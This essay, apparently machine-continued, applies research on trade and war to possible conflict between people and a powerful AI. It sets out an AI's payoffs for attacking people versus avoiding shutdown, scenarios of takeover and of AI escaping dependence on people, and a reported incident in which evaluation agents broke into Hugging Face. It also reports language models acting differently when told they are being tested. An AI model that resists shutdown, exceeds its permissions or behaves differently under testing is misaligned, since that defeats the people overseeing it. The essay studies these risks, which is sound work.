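Glick and Taylor found that wars caused large and lasting losses of trade, though Levy and Barbieri found several wars that did not. An AI's losses would depend largely on how it fought. An AI that killed most people or wrecked the power grid would lose whatever people had been supplying. An AI that took over governments and kept everyone at work would lose much less, and might get the same goods without paying for them, like the AI that taxes people in Thompson's model. Trade should therefore discourage a destructive attack more than a takeover that leaves the economy running.

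A government that loses its trade with an enemy can still govern, but at present an AI could stop running altogether if its opponents cut off its electricity. The danger is smaller if the AI has copies in places its opponents cannot reach.

Smaller clashes may do an AI little harm. Among states, Aizenman and colleagues found that diplomatic quarrels had no effect on trade. Similarly, a break-in by AI agents in 2026 did not stop OpenAI from using agents on a large scale. In July, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, OpenAI was running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. If people usually respond this way, an AI has little reason to fear losing human support over minor attacks.

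### Whether AI can replace people

In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's theory, a country loses less from war if it can buy the same goods elsewhere. Ito found that trade in specialised parts, which are hard to replace, is more strongly linked with peace than trade in general.

In late 2026, AI systems cannot replace much of what people supply, such as advanced chips. C.C. Wei, chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Power, equipment and upstream suppliers were also short (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). A month later, Nvidia and other AI chip companies still could not get enough of TSMC's most advanced production and packaging, and the unmet demand was moving to other factories (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck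 spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

New AI hardware needs dozens of specialised suppliers to work together quickly (Yu 2026, *TSIA 30*). The trade is also very large. Taiwan's exports from January to August 2026 rose by 44.2 per cent to $574.3 billion, according to *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee 2026). Data-processing machines made up a third of these exports, or about $192 billion.

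People still largely decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and copy. But none of these figures measures how much of its output an AI could produce without human help, the quantity that matters in Mohseni's model. A shortage of new chips mainly limits how fast AI can grow. Chips already installed could keep working for years, so an AI that stopped cooperating with people would need electricity and repairs long before it needed new chips.

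Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. That dependence would end with AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

People are divided among many countries, so an AI that fought one might still buy from others. The chip supply chain makes this harder for now, because it depends on so many specialised firms that losing a few could stop production. An AI could also replace human suppliers with other AI systems. As more of those systems learn to do what people do, each AI has less to lose from a break with people.

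### Who bears the loss

Ito found that trade was associated with fewer disputes between democracies but made little difference between authoritarian states, perhaps because their rulers can pass the losses on to others. An AI has no voters to answer to either, but it might bear the losses from war more directly than a dictator. If an AI wants computing power and a war halves its supply, it loses half of what it wants. But an AI that cares only about finishing its current task may lose nothing from a later shortage.

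This changes if there are many AI systems. Suppose one of a thousand systems attacks people and gains 10, and people respond by cutting the computing power of all the systems, so that each loses 1. The attacker is still better off by 9, although the systems as a group lose 990.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a similar problem in its model of AI systems that compete to spread. Helping people uses some of a system's resources. If every system benefits from a thriving human population, those that do nothing for people spread faster. People can prevent this by supporting the systems that helped them. But if they misjudge too often which systems those are, helpfulness disappears, even when no system can recover from a failure without people.

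People have the same problem among themselves, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and also benefits those who never check. Everyone therefore has reason to leave the work to others. Firms in many countries might also keep supplying an AI that had harmed people elsewhere.

### What each side expects

In Copeland's theory, trade restrains a state only while its leaders expect the trade to last. An AI might expect people to shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

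Suppose continued trade is worth 60 to an AI and being shut down is worth 0. An attack has a 20 per cent chance of success and would bring it 100, and people would shut it down if it failed. Attacking is therefore worth 20. If s is the chance that people shut the AI down anyway, then:

value of peace = 60 × (1 − s)

The AI does better by attacking once s is above 67 per cent. If trade were worth 90, the threshold would rise to 78 per cent. But if the AI is certain that people will shut it down, trade gives it no reason to hold back, however valuable the trade is. This differs from Copeland's theory, in which a state that expects a cutoff has more reason to fight the more it depends on trade.

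The example assumes that the AI minds being shut down. If it expects a successor to pursue the same goals, it has less reason to fight.

People may also expect to get less from the exchange once the AI is stronger. Suppose people now get 60 and an AI gets 40. A stronger AI would raise the total to 300 but leave people only 50, so they would do better to halt its development and keep their 60. Both sides would prefer a split of 80 for people and 220 for the AI, but people have no reason to continue unless they can trust the AI to keep to that split once it is stronger. Mohseni proves a general version of this result, in which people are more inclined to halt development the more independent and powerful they expect the later AI to be.

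Trade restrains an AI most while it still depends on people, which is also when people have the best chance of stopping it. If people expect to be displaced, they have the most reason to act during this period. An AI that expects them to do so has reason to become independent sooner, which would confirm their fears, much as in Copeland's trade-security spiral.

Displacement could also lead to conflict without any such calculation. Goldstein worries that political leaders might blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's government invaded the Falklands in 1982 to distract the public. Even large total gains from trade with AI might do little to restrain a government whose supporters had lost their jobs.

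### Whether each side can believe the other

Gartzke and colleagues argued that states can show resolve by breaking economic ties that they themselves benefit from. The nearest equivalent for AI systems might be a strike, which Goldstein mentions as a possible early form of joint action. People would lose the work, and the AI would lose whatever it receives in return. But such a signal works only if the other side knows how much the sender is giving up. Governments know roughly how much a financial crisis would hurt a rival, while people may not know what an AI values. Dafoe and Kelsey found that this kind of signalling probably explains little of the peace even among states, so it would be unwise to rely on it with AI.

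Promises are even harder when power is shifting. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to manage a gradual shift by bargaining as it happens, which makes sudden jumps more dangerous. Oneal and Russett tested a gradual shift in their distributed-lag model. The annual chance of a fatal dispute between two neighbours is 0.82 per cent if one is 50 per cent stronger for seven years, 0.94 per cent if they are equally strong throughout, and 0.86 per cent if the weaker one catches up over the seven years. The change itself therefore adds no visible danger. This is mildly reassuring about slow changes between states, but the test is not informative about an AI whose abilities might grow several times over in a year.

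Mohseni recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the AI, because any later agreement will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The arrangements would also have to bind an AI that may eventually outwit their enforcers. Once people had lost all leverage, a law could protect them only if another AI enforced it or the first AI had a built-in limit. Peace would then depend on the enforcing AI's aims or on the built-in limit, and trade would add little.

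People can test an AI in thousands of simulated crises before they trust it, which no government can do with a foreign leader. The tests help only if the AI behaves the same way outside them.

### Experiments with language models

Several researchers have put language models in simulated conflicts, and two of the experiments varied the economic cost of war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a national leader and rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. The experiment used five scenarios and varied seven factors, each with two levels. The model answered every combination 100 times, giving 64,000 answers.

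Raising the expected economic loss from at most 2 per cent of GDP to at least 5 per cent lowered the score by 6.5 points. A high chance of victory raised it by 22.9 points and strong domestic support by 25.6. The economic loss mattered more when victory was likely (9.7 points) than when it was unlikely (3.3 points). This may only be because scores were already low when victory was unlikely, so they had little room to fall. When Chupilkin repeated one scenario with other models, the effect of the economic loss ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-4o to 7.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

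These models are now old, but a later experiment found a similar order of priorities. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gave 20 newer models 32 versions of a decision to start a war, ten times each. Chupilkin then repeated everything with one added sentence, which told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. This made 12,800 judgements in all. The effects below are in standard deviations of each model's scores:

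| Factor | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Many civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Strong domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Many military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| High economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Economic cost had the smallest effect in both conditions. With the added sentence, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 points, but the effect of economic cost fell almost to zero, so the models became more peaceful for other reasons. The result also gives less reason to expect that testing will show how an AI would weigh trade against war, since a single sentence changed both the answers and the reasons behind them.

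Neither experiment varied how much two countries traded. "Economic cost" could mean lost trade, but also military spending or a recession. The models were playing human leaders and had nothing of their own to lose. An AI that needed people to supply its chips and electricity might weigh losing them quite differently from losses forecast for an imaginary country.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, comes closer to a conflict between AI systems. Two copies of a model chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a player was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and finally being attacked without attacking. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four versions, using four models:

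| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

The third version fits the idea that cooperation depends on players expecting more rounds. If players know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by attacking in it, so it makes sense to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. An AI with a fixed shutdown date would face a similar incentive. The last version suggests that even unenforceable promises may help keep the peace, although more than two-fifths of those games still ended in war.

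No player in these games lost any trade by attacking. Chupilkin mentions that later experiments could add economic interdependence. One way would be to pay each player for every peaceful round and vary the amount, with one player depending on the payment more than the other.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated societies of language-model agents and varied threats to their material conditions separately from threats to their symbolic values. They attribute the conflict between groups to the material threats. Losing one's livelihood to AI would be such a threat, but this experiment did not vary trade either.

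### Peace between very unequal sides

A powerful AI might become much stronger relative to its rivals than any state has been. Among states, very unequal pairs have fewer fatal disputes, which at first seems reassuring. Oneal and Russett measure each state's strength with an index of population, industry and military forces. Among pairs of neighbouring states, the stronger is 1.3 times as strong as the weaker at the 10th percentile of inequality and 50.7 times as strong at the 90th. Moving from the 10th to the 90th cuts the annual chance of a fatal dispute by 71 per cent, from 0.86 to about 0.25 per cent. An equivalent increase in trade dependence cuts it by 32 per cent.

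But fewer disputes may mean that the weaker side gave way. Oneal and Russett cite the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that a large imbalance of power makes force unnecessary for the strong and impractical for the weak. If a government surrenders territory under threat and nobody dies, the dispute does not count as fatal. If it gives in before anyone makes a threat, there may be no dispute on record at all. Oneal and Russett also find that an imbalance reduces fatal disputes more than disputes in general, which include threats. We would expect this if strong states still made threats and weak ones seldom fought back, but it does not prove that they did.

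The bargaining model shows how one-sided such a peace could be. Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.98 and lose 2 by fighting, so war is worth 0.98 × 100 − 2 = 96 to it, and it would reject any peaceful split that gives it less. If people would lose 30 by fighting, war is worth 0.02 × 100 − 30 = −28 to them, and they would rather give up everything than fight. Peace is possible, but people would keep at most 4 and perhaps nothing.

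Trade can improve these terms if the AI would lose it by fighting:

| Value of the trade to the AI | Least the AI accepts | Most people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 91 | 9 |
| 20 | 76 | 24 |

The table leaves out what the trade is worth to people. If they would lose another 40 without what the AI sells them, war becomes even worse for them, but the AI has no reason to offer more. Growing trade between people and AI is therefore not in itself a sign of safety, because people may depend on it much more than the AI does. Oneal and Russett's rule would capture this because it scores a pair by its less dependent member, so the score would stay low however much people came to rely on AI.

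Even the last column shows only the most that people could get. Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two met. Suppose people's standard of living was 100 before AI and would fall to 60 if the talks failed and they lost land and energy to an AI. They would accept a deal that gave them 65. The deal would be peaceful and voluntary but would still leave people much worse off than they were before AI.

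### How far the estimates stretch

Oneal and Russett's estimates come from pairs of states, all run by people who need other people to work and fight for them. Only a tenth of the neighbouring pairs have a power ratio above 50.7:1. Their model implies that each doubling of the ratio lowers the risk of a fatal dispute by about a fifth. At a ratio of 1,000:1, the risk would be about 0.09 per cent a year, but this figure extends the estimates beyond the cases behind them. Goldstein's bargaining analysis also leaves out AI systems far stronger than people.

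The model also assumes that trade lowers the odds of a dispute by the same proportion whatever the balance of power, so the 32 per cent figure does not show whether trade restrains a state fifty times as strong as its neighbour. States that lose their independence drop out of the data, so some of the worst outcomes for weak states account for very few observations.

Reverse causation would be a problem with AI too. People are more likely to buy from AI systems that have behaved well in tests, and to stop using those that have caused harm. The systems that trade most with people would then be the most peaceful, even if trade had no effect on their behaviour. Years of profitable and peaceful trade with AI would therefore be weak evidence that trade was preventing war, especially if the systems were not yet strong enough to win one.

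Finally, the studies of states estimate an average over thousands of pairs of states, while humanity might face a powerful AI only once. Suppose the chance of war with it were 1 per cent a year and trade lowered that chance by 30 per cent, the CSIS estimate for a doubling of trade between states. The chance of at least one war over fifty years would then fall from about 39 to about 30 per cent. Unlike many defeated states, humanity might not recover from losing such a war.
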